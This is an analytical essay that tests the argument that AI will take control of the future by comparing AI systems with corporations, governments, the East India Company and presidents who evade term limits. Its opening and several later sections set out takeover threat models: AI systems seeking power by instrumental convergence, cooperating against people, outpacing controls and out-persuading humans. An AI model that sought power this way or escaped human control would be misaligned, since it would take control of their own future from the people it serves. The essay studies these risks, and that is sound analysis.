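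The next claim is that those goals will probably be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals people want, and most other goals would give it reasons to control as much as it could. For example, a system that aimed only to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue by openly harming society. The last claim is that such systems could take control of the future, quickly through much better technology and strategy, or slowly by gaining more resources than people have.

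Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". The details about machine learning no longer fit, but the rest of the argument still applies fairly well. Companies pursue goals because investors reward them for it. Nobody knows how to give a company goals that exactly match society's. Money and influence would help a company achieve almost any goal. A large company can also do many things that no individual can do, so it should gain resources faster than people do.

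The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, if applied to companies, implies that they will probably take control of the future from humanity, which few people believe. Grace accepts that companies seek power, that their goals differ from people's and that this causes real problems. But people and other organizations have kept those problems roughly under control. If the argument is wrong about companies, it can't be enough to establish its conclusion about AI.

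Grace mentions three possible explanations. The people inside companies may restrain them, companies may not be intelligent enough, or they may not pursue their goals consistently enough. Any of these could be correct, but defenders of the argument about AI then have to include the correct explanation in it and show that AI systems differ from companies in that respect. Grace still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

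The comparison relies on companies staying under control, and most of the evidence that they do comes from the last two centuries. If companies were slowly gaining control of society over a much longer period, the early stages might look much like the present.

### Abilities that grow with headcount

One reply is that companies are superhuman only at tasks that many people can share. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, makes this argument. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because many people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team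 that voted on its moves. According to Arbital, corporate strategy seems to be more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies often act less intelligently than their smartest employee.

A simple model shows why extra people help so little with strategy. Suppose everyone in a company proposes one plan, and the plans' quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best plan from ten people would score about 115, from 100 people about 125, from 1,000 about 132, and from a million about 149. The gains would be even smaller if people tended to think of similar plans.

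A company may also be unable to use a good strategy if its leaders are not clever enough to see that it is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move one expert commentator first thought was a mistake. If a member of a human team had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it.

Adding people does not speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. Companies can do a great deal of work in a year, but they often take months to react to something new, which gives rivals and governments time to respond.

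This reply explains why companies have not taken over, but it also raises the level of capability an AI system would need to do so. In Grace's outline, the system needs only to be somewhat more capable than the best human. If Arbital is right, it needs to be much faster than people or much better at strategy, because a company can have superhuman breadth and output and still stay under control. The corporate record is mildly reassuring about an AI system that resembles a large staff of ordinary experts working at human speed, but it is little evidence about a system that thinks far faster or better than anyone.

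Grace also gives reasons to doubt that brilliance matters as much as this reply assumes. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the world, because modern people share knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. If power comes mainly from knowledge and organization, companies are a better test than Arbital suggests. However, Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, in which case they could surpass companies at both.

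### Limits on a firm's growth

Other defenders of the argument no longer rely on an AI system that is slightly better than a person. They expect people to keep building more capable systems, because some aims, such as preventing all disease, are extremely hard. Competition also makes some aims harder. A political party might first want an AI system that can win an election, and later need one that can beat a rival party that has the same kind of system. If this continues, some systems will eventually be able to overpower humanity.

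Companies have no obvious way to reach that point. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 of the world's people. A larger company needs more managers and meetings to coordinate its staff, so each new employee may add less than the one before. On this view, companies have stayed under control because they have always been much weaker than everyone else combined, and their good record would not carry over to an agent without that limit.

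But the strength an agent needs to take over also changes over time. One modern soldier could defeat many ancient ones but can't conquer a small city alone today, because other people have modern weapons too. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI systems and may use some systems to restrain others. These controls would fail if the systems cooperated against people, or if they improved much faster than the means of controlling them.

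People could also lose control without any single AI system seizing it. They might still own every company but find it harder to get what they want, because they no longer understood the systems acting for them. Large companies are a partial precedent. Companies sometimes trick their customers, but most people are better off than they would be without companies. This might not continue if AI systems became much better at persuading people than people were at noticing that they were being persuaded.

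Grace's comparison still matters if companies are too weak to take over. The risk then depends on how an AI system's power compares with everyone else's, which determines p, the chance that a grab for power succeeds. Grace points out that the attempt also has to be worth the effort. An AI system that wanted to raise Amazon's market share within the law, for example, might never find that killing everyone was the best way to do so. For nearly all human goals, taking over the world takes far too much effort to consider, and it would have to take enormously less for AI systems before it became their best option. Defenders of the argument expect that it would, but companies can't settle this, because none has ever been able to take over the world that easily.

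### Governments as a comparison

The most powerful human organizations are governments, and some critics think Grace should have looked at them. The governments of the United States and China have more money than any company and can use force. If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, the fairest comparison is with the most powerful organizations.

Governments have a worse record than companies. Several have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have come close to using them by mistake or in a crisis. Some have seized vast power over their own people or their neighbours and caused disasters that killed millions. Companies might have done the same if they had been the strongest organizations, but governments don't let them keep nuclear weapons. The East India Company, which came to rule much of India, shows that a firm can behave like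 a conquering state when nobody stops it.

No government has ever ruled the whole world, but other governments stopped many of the most ambitious ones, so this is not evidence that they would have been satisfied with less. Governments also have different aims from companies. A company answers to its owners, while a government claims to protect its citizens and may arm itself because it fears an attack. Governments' worse record could therefore come from fear or ideology as well as from greater power.

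The argument still seems to prove too much if we replace "AI system" with "government", since governments have not destroyed humanity or taken permanent control of it. So Grace's logical point still holds, and the argument needs a further premise. But the problems with governments are harder to describe as roughly under control, and the good behaviour of companies looks more like a result of their being subject to governments.

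### What companies spend on politics

Companies that wanted as much power as possible would have good reasons to influence governments, which tax, regulate and buy from them. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American companies and other donors spent so little on politics when government decisions were worth so much to them. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examined the same question using figures from the 2000 elections.

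Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for those elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Individuals gave almost $2.4 billion of it, an average of about $115 each. Companies, unions and other associations gave only about $380 million from their own funds.

Companies could have given more. A company could not donate directly to a candidate, but it could set up a political action committee (PAC) to collect money from its managers. Only 60% of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies, had one. A PAC could give each candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700, and only 4% were at or near the limit.

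Political donations have sometimes appeared to earn very high returns. One study estimated that Congress would have voted down the sugar subsidy in 1985 without the sugar industry's donations. The industry gave $192,000 and received benefits worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar donated. If companies could reliably earn such returns, even a moderately greedy company should have donated much more.

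Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that donations usually buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how members of Congress voted. In three out of four tests, donations either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. In their own analysis, which compared the same members over time, changes in donations did not lead to changes in votes. Members depended on voters and their party to keep their seats, and could raise enough money from individuals to do without any particular company.

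*Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, compares most political giving to charity, on the grounds that people give because they care about politics or enjoy taking part. In a sample of 94 top executives, political donations came to about 0.05% of their pay, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, campaign contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over 100 years. Another study found that 15 large companies gave about 100 times as much to charity as to political campaigns.

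These findings are weaker evidence of modest ambition than they seem, because a company with an unlimited desire for power would also keep its money if an extra donation bought almost no influence. The donation figures also leave out lobbying, which may be a better way to change the details of a law. They do show that companies have not found a cheap way to buy control of the American government through campaign donations.

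The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* allowed far more corporate money into elections. Much of it goes to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate influence, counted $650 million of corporate spending on the 2026 midterm elections by the end of June, 38% of all the corporate money it had counted since 2010. The group had counted $248 million for the 2024 elections by August 2024 (White, 2024).

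The increase is much smaller when measured from 2000 instead of 2010. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so the $380 million that organizations gave then would be worth around $700 million today. Company spending has probably still grown after inflation, because the 2000 total included donations from unions and the 2026 count stopped four months before the election.

Three industries accounted for 57% of corporate spending on the 2026 midterms through the end of March, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026). Cryptocurrency firms spent $189 million, large technology and AI companies $60 million, and online betting companies $46 million. All three industries are fairly new, and lawmakers are still deciding how to regulate them. Companies thus seem to spend heavily on politics when they expect a decision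 that could determine whether their business succeeds, and much less at other times. This looks like seeking power for a particular purpose, although a company that wanted unlimited power would also spend most when it could gain the most.

### The AI industry in the 2026 elections

AI companies and some of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. Even if they had given all the money, it would have been about 0.01% of their combined value.

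The donors also disagreed with one another. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

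After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Campaign finance and industry observers thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. In their largest bet on a competitive race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

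Fortune (2026) reached a similar view in June, reporting that after 35 elections AI companies were getting very little for their political spending. Campaign Legal Center, however, argues that companies in general tend to get the policies they pay for. It thinks the AI industry had already gained influence over policy by giving money to President Trump's incoming administration.

Both could be right, because lost elections are a poor measure of political influence. A politician who saw millions of dollars go into the Bores race might avoid offending either network, and a donation to a candidate who is certain to win may help the donor get a meeting later. But these companies could not simply buy the result they wanted, despite spending large sums. Voters stopped some of their efforts, and other AI donors worked against them.

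### How long companies last

An agent that used its power to gain more power should become harder to destroy over time. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) examined whether older companies were less likely to die in *The mortality of companies*, using data on more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting its sales as a separate listed firm.

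Listed companies had a half-life of about ten years, whatever their industry. A firm that had lasted 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next decade as one that had lasted five. At this rate, only about one in 1,000 companies would remain after a century.

The estimated half-life depends on whether it includes companies that still existed in 2009. Counting only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period gives about seven years, but leaves out many of the longest-lived firms. When Daepp and colleagues included the survivors, they estimated that 5.8% of companies disappeared each year, which implies a half-life of about 12 years. They also thought a constant rate might underestimate how many companies last an extremely long time.

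Companies' death rate barely falls with age, as it should if they could steadily turn their existing power into more security. Rivals, new technology and changes in demand seem to threaten old companies about as much as young ones. However, age is only a rough guide to power, and a few very large companies could be much safer than average without affecting this result.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of these deaths, far more than bankruptcy (4.5%) or liquidation (3.5%). When one company buys another, it gains the other's staff and assets, so power can become more concentrated even as firms disappear. The acquired company's shareholders often benefit too, since buyers usually have to offer more than the current share price. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will protect their survival, but shareholders who want money have reason to keep a company going only until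 someone offers them enough for it.

### Owners, managers and staff

The owners' willingness to sell is one sign that a company may not have a single goal. Owners mostly want their shares to be worth more. Managers may want a bigger staff, a safer job or an easier life, and employees may care most about their wages and colleagues. The company's actions are partly a compromise among these goals and may not be the best way to reach any one of them. Arbital notes that companies sometimes act as though they want to survive, and sometimes as though their executives are too lazy to face the competition.

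The people who would take the risks in a company's grab for power would often receive little of the gain. Suppose an illegal scheme has an even chance of earning a company $1 billion, and the executive who would run it owns 0.1% of the shares. If it succeeds, the executive's shares rise in value by about $1 million. If it fails, the executive could go to prison. A company that was a single agent might accept the gamble, but this executive has good reason to refuse. Arbital similarly argues that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all of the benefit.

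A large scheme also needs many people to keep quiet. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of refusing to help and reporting it. With 50 people, the scheme has a 36% chance of staying secret, and with 200 people, less than 2%. These odds assume that people decide independently, which overstates how willing they are to report wrongdoing. A company can choose loyal people, divide the work so that few understand its purpose, or rely on employees to copy colleagues who say nothing. But even loyal staff can leave, taking knowledge the company may need.

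Companies therefore have a restraint that would be missing from an AI system with one consistent goal and no need for human help. This is a strong reply to Grace, and one she anticipated, but defenders of the argument still have to show that AI systems would be more consistent than companies. Grace suggests that an AI system in charge of Walmart's profits might behave like a person in that job, who plans and forecasts but doesn't manipulate everyone's brains to increase sales. A commenter on her post objected that competition would favour a system that acts like the best possible investor over one that acts like a human investor. The disagreement is partly about what customers will want, since Grace thinks employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

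The people inside a company restrain it only when they object to what it does. According to Arbital, some companies, such as tobacco companies, have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, even though their employees would not let themselves be turned into paperclips. Tobacco companies have always found workers willing to make and sell cigarettes. Most of these workers come to no harm from the job, the product is legal, and anyone who resigns in protest is easy to replace.

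## The East India Company, a firm that became a government

The English East India Company raised armies and conquered territory. Governments today don't let companies do either, even if their employees would go along. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) quotes the politician Thomas Macaulay, who found it strange in 1833 that a society of traders governed more people and commanded a larger army than the British government did directly.

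The Company's founders wanted to import spices, so its history shows how an ordinary commercial goal can lead a firm to become a government. The directors in London and their officers in India often wanted different things, so we need to know which of them made each decision.

### From trading posts to Plassey

In the 1590s the Dutch began sailing around Africa to buy spices in what is now Indonesia, at a tenth of the price English merchants paid in the Middle East. In a 2019 interview on the podcast Travels Through Time, *William Dalrymple*, the historian William Dalrymple describes how London merchants met in 1599 to raise money for voyages of their own. The royal charter of 1600 gave them a monopoly on English trade with Asia and the right to make laws and punish offenders. They needed this kind of authority because a message took about five months to reach England from India.

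The Crown later granted the Company much more, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022). From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. It gained Bombay in 1669 and could mint money from 1677.

After the Dutch drove the English out of the spice islands, the Company turned to Indian cloth, which it traded from fortified posts at Madras, Bombay and, from 1690, Calcutta. The forts protected its goods from European rivals and local rulers. In an interview with Middlebury College, the historian Ian Barrow says the Company was violent from the beginning because it had to contend with the Spanish and the Dutch.

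The directors already wanted more than trade. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it "must make us a nation in India". They admired the Dutch company, which paid for its forts and soldiers out of local taxes. But the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, was too strong for them. Peers (2012), in a review of Stern's book, notes that the Company fought the Nawab of Bengal, the province's Mughal governor, in the late 1680s. The Company lost and had to ask the emperor's pardon.

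For the next half-century the Company relied mainly on petitions and gifts. The embassy that won new trading rights from the emperor in 1717 set out with presents worth 200,000 rupees. According to Stern, the directors worried about the expense, then gave the embassy's leader a £5,000 bonus when it succeeded.

The Mughal empire began to break up after 1707, and provincial governors became rulers in all but name. From the 1740s the wars between Britain and France spread to India, and the Company's forces grew from a handful of guards into armies (National Army Museum, *Armies of the East India Company*). Then London received a report that a French fleet was heading for Bengal. According to Dalrymple, the report was wrong, but the directors ordered Calcutta to strengthen its defences and persuaded Parliament to send a force under Robert Clive. The Nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, had not agreed to the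 new fortifications, and he captured Calcutta in 1756.

Clive recaptured Calcutta in January 1757, which was roughly what London wanted. The Nawab's banker then offered £2 million to have the Nawab replaced. In June Clive defeated the Nawab at Plassey, and the Company gave the title to Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's generals. Clive and his colleagues in Bengal made this decision themselves. They overthrew the government of Bengal in five months, half the time it would have taken to write to London for instructions and get a reply.

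### Taxes and soldiers

The Company soon replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who was more independent than it expected and rebuilt Bengal's army. After losing a war with the Company, Mir Qasim allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of Awadh, a neighbouring state. The Company defeated the alliance at Buxar in 1764. The next year Clive made the emperor grant the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

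This solved an old trading problem. Indians wanted few European goods, so the Company had always paid for cloth with shiploads of silver and gold. Now it could tax Indians and use the money to buy their cloth. Clive made the decision in India, but the directors readily accepted it and told their staff to buy as many Indian goods as they could.

Srivastava quotes Clive arguing in 1765 that the Company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". Clive also wanted more European soldiers, and called this the only way to secure riches and stability. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of reasoning. The Company wanted profit, needed territory to secure that profit, and needed an army to hold the territory.

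The table's revenue estimates come from Roy (2010), *Rethinking the Origins of British India*. Its army figures come from Dalrymple for 1764 and from Cartwright (2022), *The Armies of the East India Company*, for the nineteenth century. Clive gave the 1769 figures to Parliament.

| Date | Soldiers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1764 | 19,000 (one army, at Patna) | £3 million |
| 1769 | 50,000 | £5–6 million |
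| 1800 | – | £8 million |
| 1818–1823 | 237,000 (1823) | £13 million (1818) |
| 1853–1857 | 275,000 (1857) | £21 million (1853) |

Clive probably exaggerated the revenue, since Roy found no dramatic increase just after the Company took over Bengal's taxes. But revenue clearly grew over the long term, which was unusual for India at the time. Most Indian states lost revenue as they fought, partly because they rewarded commanders with rights over land and taxes. The Company held the richest farmland and kept more of the taxes, so it could pay for regular soldiers, about seven in eight of whom were Indian.

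### Profit, private fortunes and defence

Profit explains why the directors kept Bengal, but it explains the later wars less well. By Roy's figures, the military took 81% of the revenue in the Company's three main territories in 1796–97. The Company's debt rose from 120% of a year's revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. Revenue from new territory thus went largely to the army that conquered and held it. Roy also cites the historian P. J. Marshall, who found that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as bad for a trading company.

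Officers in India had better reasons to favour it. The directors had long let employees trade within Asia for their own profit, and Erikson, in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014), credits this policy with much of the Company's commercial success. Erikson and Peter Bearman studied 4,572 of its voyages and found that captains also left their official routes to trade privately, which the Company formally condemned (Columbia Magazine, 2006). These detours opened new markets. Erikson's book ends in 1757 and explains the growth of trade, not the conquests, but it shows that employees were used to serving both the Company and themselves.

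When Clive heard about the victory at Buxar, he sent a coded message telling his banker to mortgage all his properties and buy Company shares. *William Dalrymple has nailed the East India Company for what it was* (Sattin, 2019) describes a parliamentary committee that examined allegations of bribery, including £210 million of "presents" over eight years, apparently in today's money. Unlike a modern executive with 0.1% of a company's shares, Clive stood to gain a fortune, and the nearest English court that might have punished him was months away.

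Fear of attack best explains the fortifications and the army's early growth. The French had captured Madras, and Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta. Fear of the French can't explain everything that followed, because the Company defeated them decisively in 1760 and was still conquering territory in the 1850s. But it also had Indian enemies. Roy describes a market for protection in which the Marathas, a group of powerful states in western and central India, demanded payment from richer and weaker neighbours. Without an army, the Company might have lost its trade to whoever took Bengal, and each conquest gave it a longer border to defend.

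Historians disagree about how far the Company intended to rule. Dalrymple describes an almost unregulated private company that conquered for profit. Stern argues that it was a kind of government long before Plassey, with its own courts, taxes and wars. Roy gives more weight to circumstances. A summary of an interview with him, in the Historical Association's *Economic History of Empire*, traces British rule to "accidental power grabs" as the Mughal Empire declined. According to the magazine Open, he also thinks the Company ruled India "because many Indians wanted it to". The evidence for this is mainly about bankers and merchants, who feared disorder more than they feared the Company, and little of it is about what peasants wanted.

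These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors wanted revenue and authority by the 1680s, as Stern says, but for decades they could not take much of either. In the 1750s and 1760s the Company fought a single province, and then three allies who distrusted one another. It had more soldiers and better weapons by then, but the collapse of the empire made an old ambition much easier to achieve, so *p* in the first section's inequality had risen.

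The Company's ambitions may also have grown with its power. In 1698 the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company. When Parliament tried to regulate them in the 1770s, they spoke only of rights. Srivastava, who studied the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, argues that they had stopped seeing their power as lent by the Crown. The directors may have just chosen the words most likely to win the argument, but they also fought hard to keep control of appointments in India.

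### Famine and the return of control

Drought struck Bengal in 1769, and the famine that followed lasted into 1770. The Company kept collecting taxes. Dalrymple says that the Company had stripped Bengal of its wealth and that a fifth of the population starved. Estimates of the population the Company ruled there range from 10 million to Clive's 20 million, so a fifth would be two to four million. Nobody counted the dead, and these figures are rough, but the Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money* also refers to millions of deaths.

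Parliament stepped in when the Company ran out of money. Since 1767 the Company had owed the government £400,000 a year to keep Bengal's revenues. Within three years corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers had left it unable to pay. The prime minister, Lord North, offered a loan of £1.5 million in exchange for more government oversight of the Company. The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general for the Company's Indian territories, but North avoided the question of who owned Bengal.

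The British government had reasons to be lenient with the Company. Many members of Parliament had links to it, and the government depended on it for money. Customs duties on the Company's imports at one time supplied a tenth of the government's revenue. *Company-state at home* (Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Company also helped to build Britain's capacity to raise taxes.

Distance weakened the new controls as well. In 1782 Parliament asked the directors to remove the first governor-general, Warren Hastings. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October because he was doing well in a war. They had also told him not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers" (Indian states). In 1784 Hastings intervened in Delhi anyway, arguing that the Mughal emperor's authority was too fleeting for him to count as one.

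The India Act of 1784 put six government commissioners in charge of the Company's rule and forbade the Company to pursue schemes of conquest. The House of Commons later impeached Hastings for his conduct in India, and the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833, when it stopped trading altogether. It continued to govern India until the Crown took over in 1858, a year after many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Barrow, whom Cartwright quotes, estimates that the war that followed the rebellion and the famines it caused may have killed 800,000 Indians.

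Britain first seriously regulated the Company 16 years after Plassey, gained formal authority over its rule after 27 years, and replaced it after 101. The India Act of 1784 did not stop the conquests. The Company went on to fight Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs, and by the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the subcontinent. Parliament had made the Company answer to Britain, but successive British governments accepted most of what it conquered. Indians had no comparable way to hold the Company or the British government to account.

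### A company that did not conquer

The East India Company is famous because it conquered so much, so we can't use its history to estimate how often trading companies turn into governments. The Dutch company also came to rule territory in Asia, and the French one tried and failed. But many chartered companies, which held trading rights from a government, never ruled anyone.

Some of the people who ran the East India Company also ran the Levant Company, which traded with the Ottoman Empire. The Levant Company's head, Thomas Smythe, called the 1599 meeting that led to the East India Company, and several of its senior members attended. These merchants presumably wanted profit about as much in both businesses, yet the Levant Company never raised an army to conquer Ottoman land.

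The Levant Company faced a much stronger government than the East India Company did. The sultan let English merchants live and trade in cities such as Aleppo, and could withdraw his permission. The Ottoman Empire lost some control over its provinces in the eighteenth century, but it did not collapse as the Mughal Empire did. The Levant Company's members also traded separately with their own money for most of its history, so it had no large common fund to spend on soldiers. We can't tell from one comparison how much each difference mattered. The Levant Company never governed a province, and it gave up its charter in 1825.

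## Presidents at the end of their terms

The Levant Company never had a realistic chance of ruling Ottoman land, so we can't know what its merchants would have done with one. Presidents in their last legal term often have a chance to take more power. They run a government and usually command an army, and they must either leave or look for a way to stay. Most countries with directly elected presidents limit them to a set number of terms, usually two, so many leaders have faced this choice.

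### How many try to stay

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed nearly every country that has had presidential term limits since 2000. They found 234 occasions in 106 countries when a president's time in office was due to end between 2000 and August 2018. They used news reports and earlier research to work out whether each president had tried to stay.

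About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. The survey found 60 attempts in all, 46 of them by leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections. Six of the 60 would have benefited a past or future president instead of the current one.

The survey recorded whether presidents tried to stay in office, not whether they wanted to, so the share who wanted to stay is probably higher than a third. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, for example, admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried, because he knew he would fail. The survey counts him as having made no attempt.

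None of the 60 attempts involved openly ignoring the constitution. The table shows the main method used in each.

| Method | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 15 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 1 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 4 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 0 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 0 |
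| Total | 60 | 20 |

If a constitutional amendment allows further terms, even a president who would never break the law can stay in office. Respect for the constitution would not stop him, so he would step down only if he believed that presidents ought to.

The most powerful presidents also sought the most extra time in office. Of the 40 amendments, sixteen proposed to abolish term limits, and all of them succeeded. Fifteen proposed to add a term, and eleven of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues think weaker presidents choose the milder proposal because they doubt they could abolish the limit. Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan was due to finish his term in 2006, but a referendum in 2003 let him run twice more, and another in 2016 removed the limit. We would expect this pattern if the desire for power doesn't level off, although abolishing a limit also saves a president from having to fight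 over it again.

### Attempts since 2018

*Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. In 2025 alone, presidents cleared the way to extend their rule in Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau. We can't add the 36 countries to the earlier 60 attempts, because the two counts overlap and the newer one covers only leaders still in office. The newer count also leaves out presidents who left office on time, so we can't use it to calculate how often presidents extend their rule.

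In July 2026, President Emmerson Mnangagwa of Zimbabwe signed amendments that lengthen terms from five years to seven, keep him in office until 2030 and let Parliament choose future presidents. He had promised to leave in 2028, when his second term was due to end. The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa defends Zimbabwe’s term extension after once pledging to leave office* (2026) reports that he explained the change as a "collective decision".

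The amendments that extended Zimbabwean President Mnangagwa's rule to 2030 also gave members of Parliament two more years in their own jobs. The National Assembly approved the final version by 226 votes to 41, according to The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026). Within days, a branch of the ruling party was pushing for him to remain until 2037, as allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports. People around a president often depend on him for their positions, so an attempt to stay may reflect their ambitions as well as his.

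Other recent attempts failed. Macky Sall of Senegal tried to delay the February 2024 election, but the Constitutional Council blocked him. In Indonesia, powerful members of Joko Widodo's coalition stopped him from seeking a third term.

US President Donald Trump wore a "Trump 2028" hat to a press dinner in July 2026. The next month, he called the law against a third term "very strong" but left the question open, according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). According to the Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'*, he later said that he would like to run again but that the constitution prevents it. So by his own account, an external check is keeping him from running, rather than a lack of desire.

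### Washington and Tandja

When George Washington declined a third term in 1796, the American constitution set no limit on the number of terms a president could serve, and the electors had chosen him unanimously in both previous elections. In the first section's inequality, his chance of success p was close to 1 and the penalty for failure F was close to 0. He must have declined because the work was a burden, because he didn't much want the office, or because he thought he ought to leave.

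George Washington probably had several reasons for not seeking a third term. He was 64, he had already wanted to retire after his first term, and hostile newspapers had made the job less pleasant. He also cared about the example he was setting for a new republic. He did accept some power again in 1798, when war with France seemed likely and he agreed to command the army.

Osborne (2026) explains in *Can a US president run for a third term?* that later presidents kept to two terms for nearly 150 years. This was not always by choice, and the custom held partly because parties enforced it. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880 but failed to win his party's nomination. Franklin Roosevelt, a popular president, chose to break the custom and won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. The two-term limit became law in 1951.

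Mamadou Tandja won the presidency of Niger in 1999 under a constitution that limited presidents to two five-year terms and prohibited amending that limit. In May 2009, the last year of his second term, he announced a referendum that would give him three more years, during which the country would adopt a new constitution without term limits. He said he needed the time to finish development projects.

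The Constitutional Court advised that the referendum was illegal. Tandja dissolved parliament that month, and when the court formally ruled against him in June, he replaced its judges and began to rule by decree. The opposition boycotted the referendum in August, and officials reported that 90% of voters had approved it. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional organization, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. In February 2010 the army overthrew him, and a new constitution restored the two-term limit.

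Versteeg and colleagues say that no president in their survey ignored the constitution outright, but Tandja may be an exception. He dissolved parliament and then invoked an emergency power that required parliament's approval.

Eight days after the coup in Niger, Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Uribe had already changed the constitution once to win a second term, and some reports put his approval at 90%, but he accepted the decision and stepped down. Niger's President Tandja, who had also wanted to stay, had replaced his country's court. Uribe may have respected the court more, or he may have expected that defying it would fail.

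### Why some presidents leave

Presidents usually weigh their chances before they try to stay in office, and two-thirds of the attempts in the survey succeeded. With the first section's starting numbers, an agent with a two-thirds chance of success weighs a gain of 66.7 against a loss of 21.7, and acts. The penalty it assigns to breaking its own norms would have to be 55 instead of 10 to hold it back at those odds. The units are arbitrary, but the example illustrates how strong a president's scruples may need to be when the odds are good.

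Courts seldom stop presidents' attempts to stay in office past the end of their terms. They helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts, and Colombia's court was the only one in the survey to stop an attempt. Senegal's Constitutional Council has since stopped one too.

Popular resistance was much more effective, defeating 12 of the 15 failed amendments. It often surprised the president, because people under a repressive government hide what they think until a protest shows them how many others agree. In 2014, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso seemed to have enough votes in parliament to extend his 27-year rule, but protesters burned down the parliament building and the army made him resign. He had misjudged his chances, so his failure isn't evidence about whether his ambition had a limit.

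Party rivals have their own reasons to want a president gone, since they can't take his place while he stays. Presidents in Zambia and Nigeria failed because their parties turned against them. In Malawi, a proposal to abolish term limits fell three votes short in 2002 after eight members of the president's own party opposed it. (The survey's count apparently places Malawi under the milder proposal that followed, since it lists no failed attempts at abolition.)

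Old age restrains presidents less than we might expect. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who is 81, had parliament remove both the term limit and the maximum age for presidents. Paul Biya still governs Cameroon at 93. These are extreme examples, and a list of elderly rulers leaves out those who retired.

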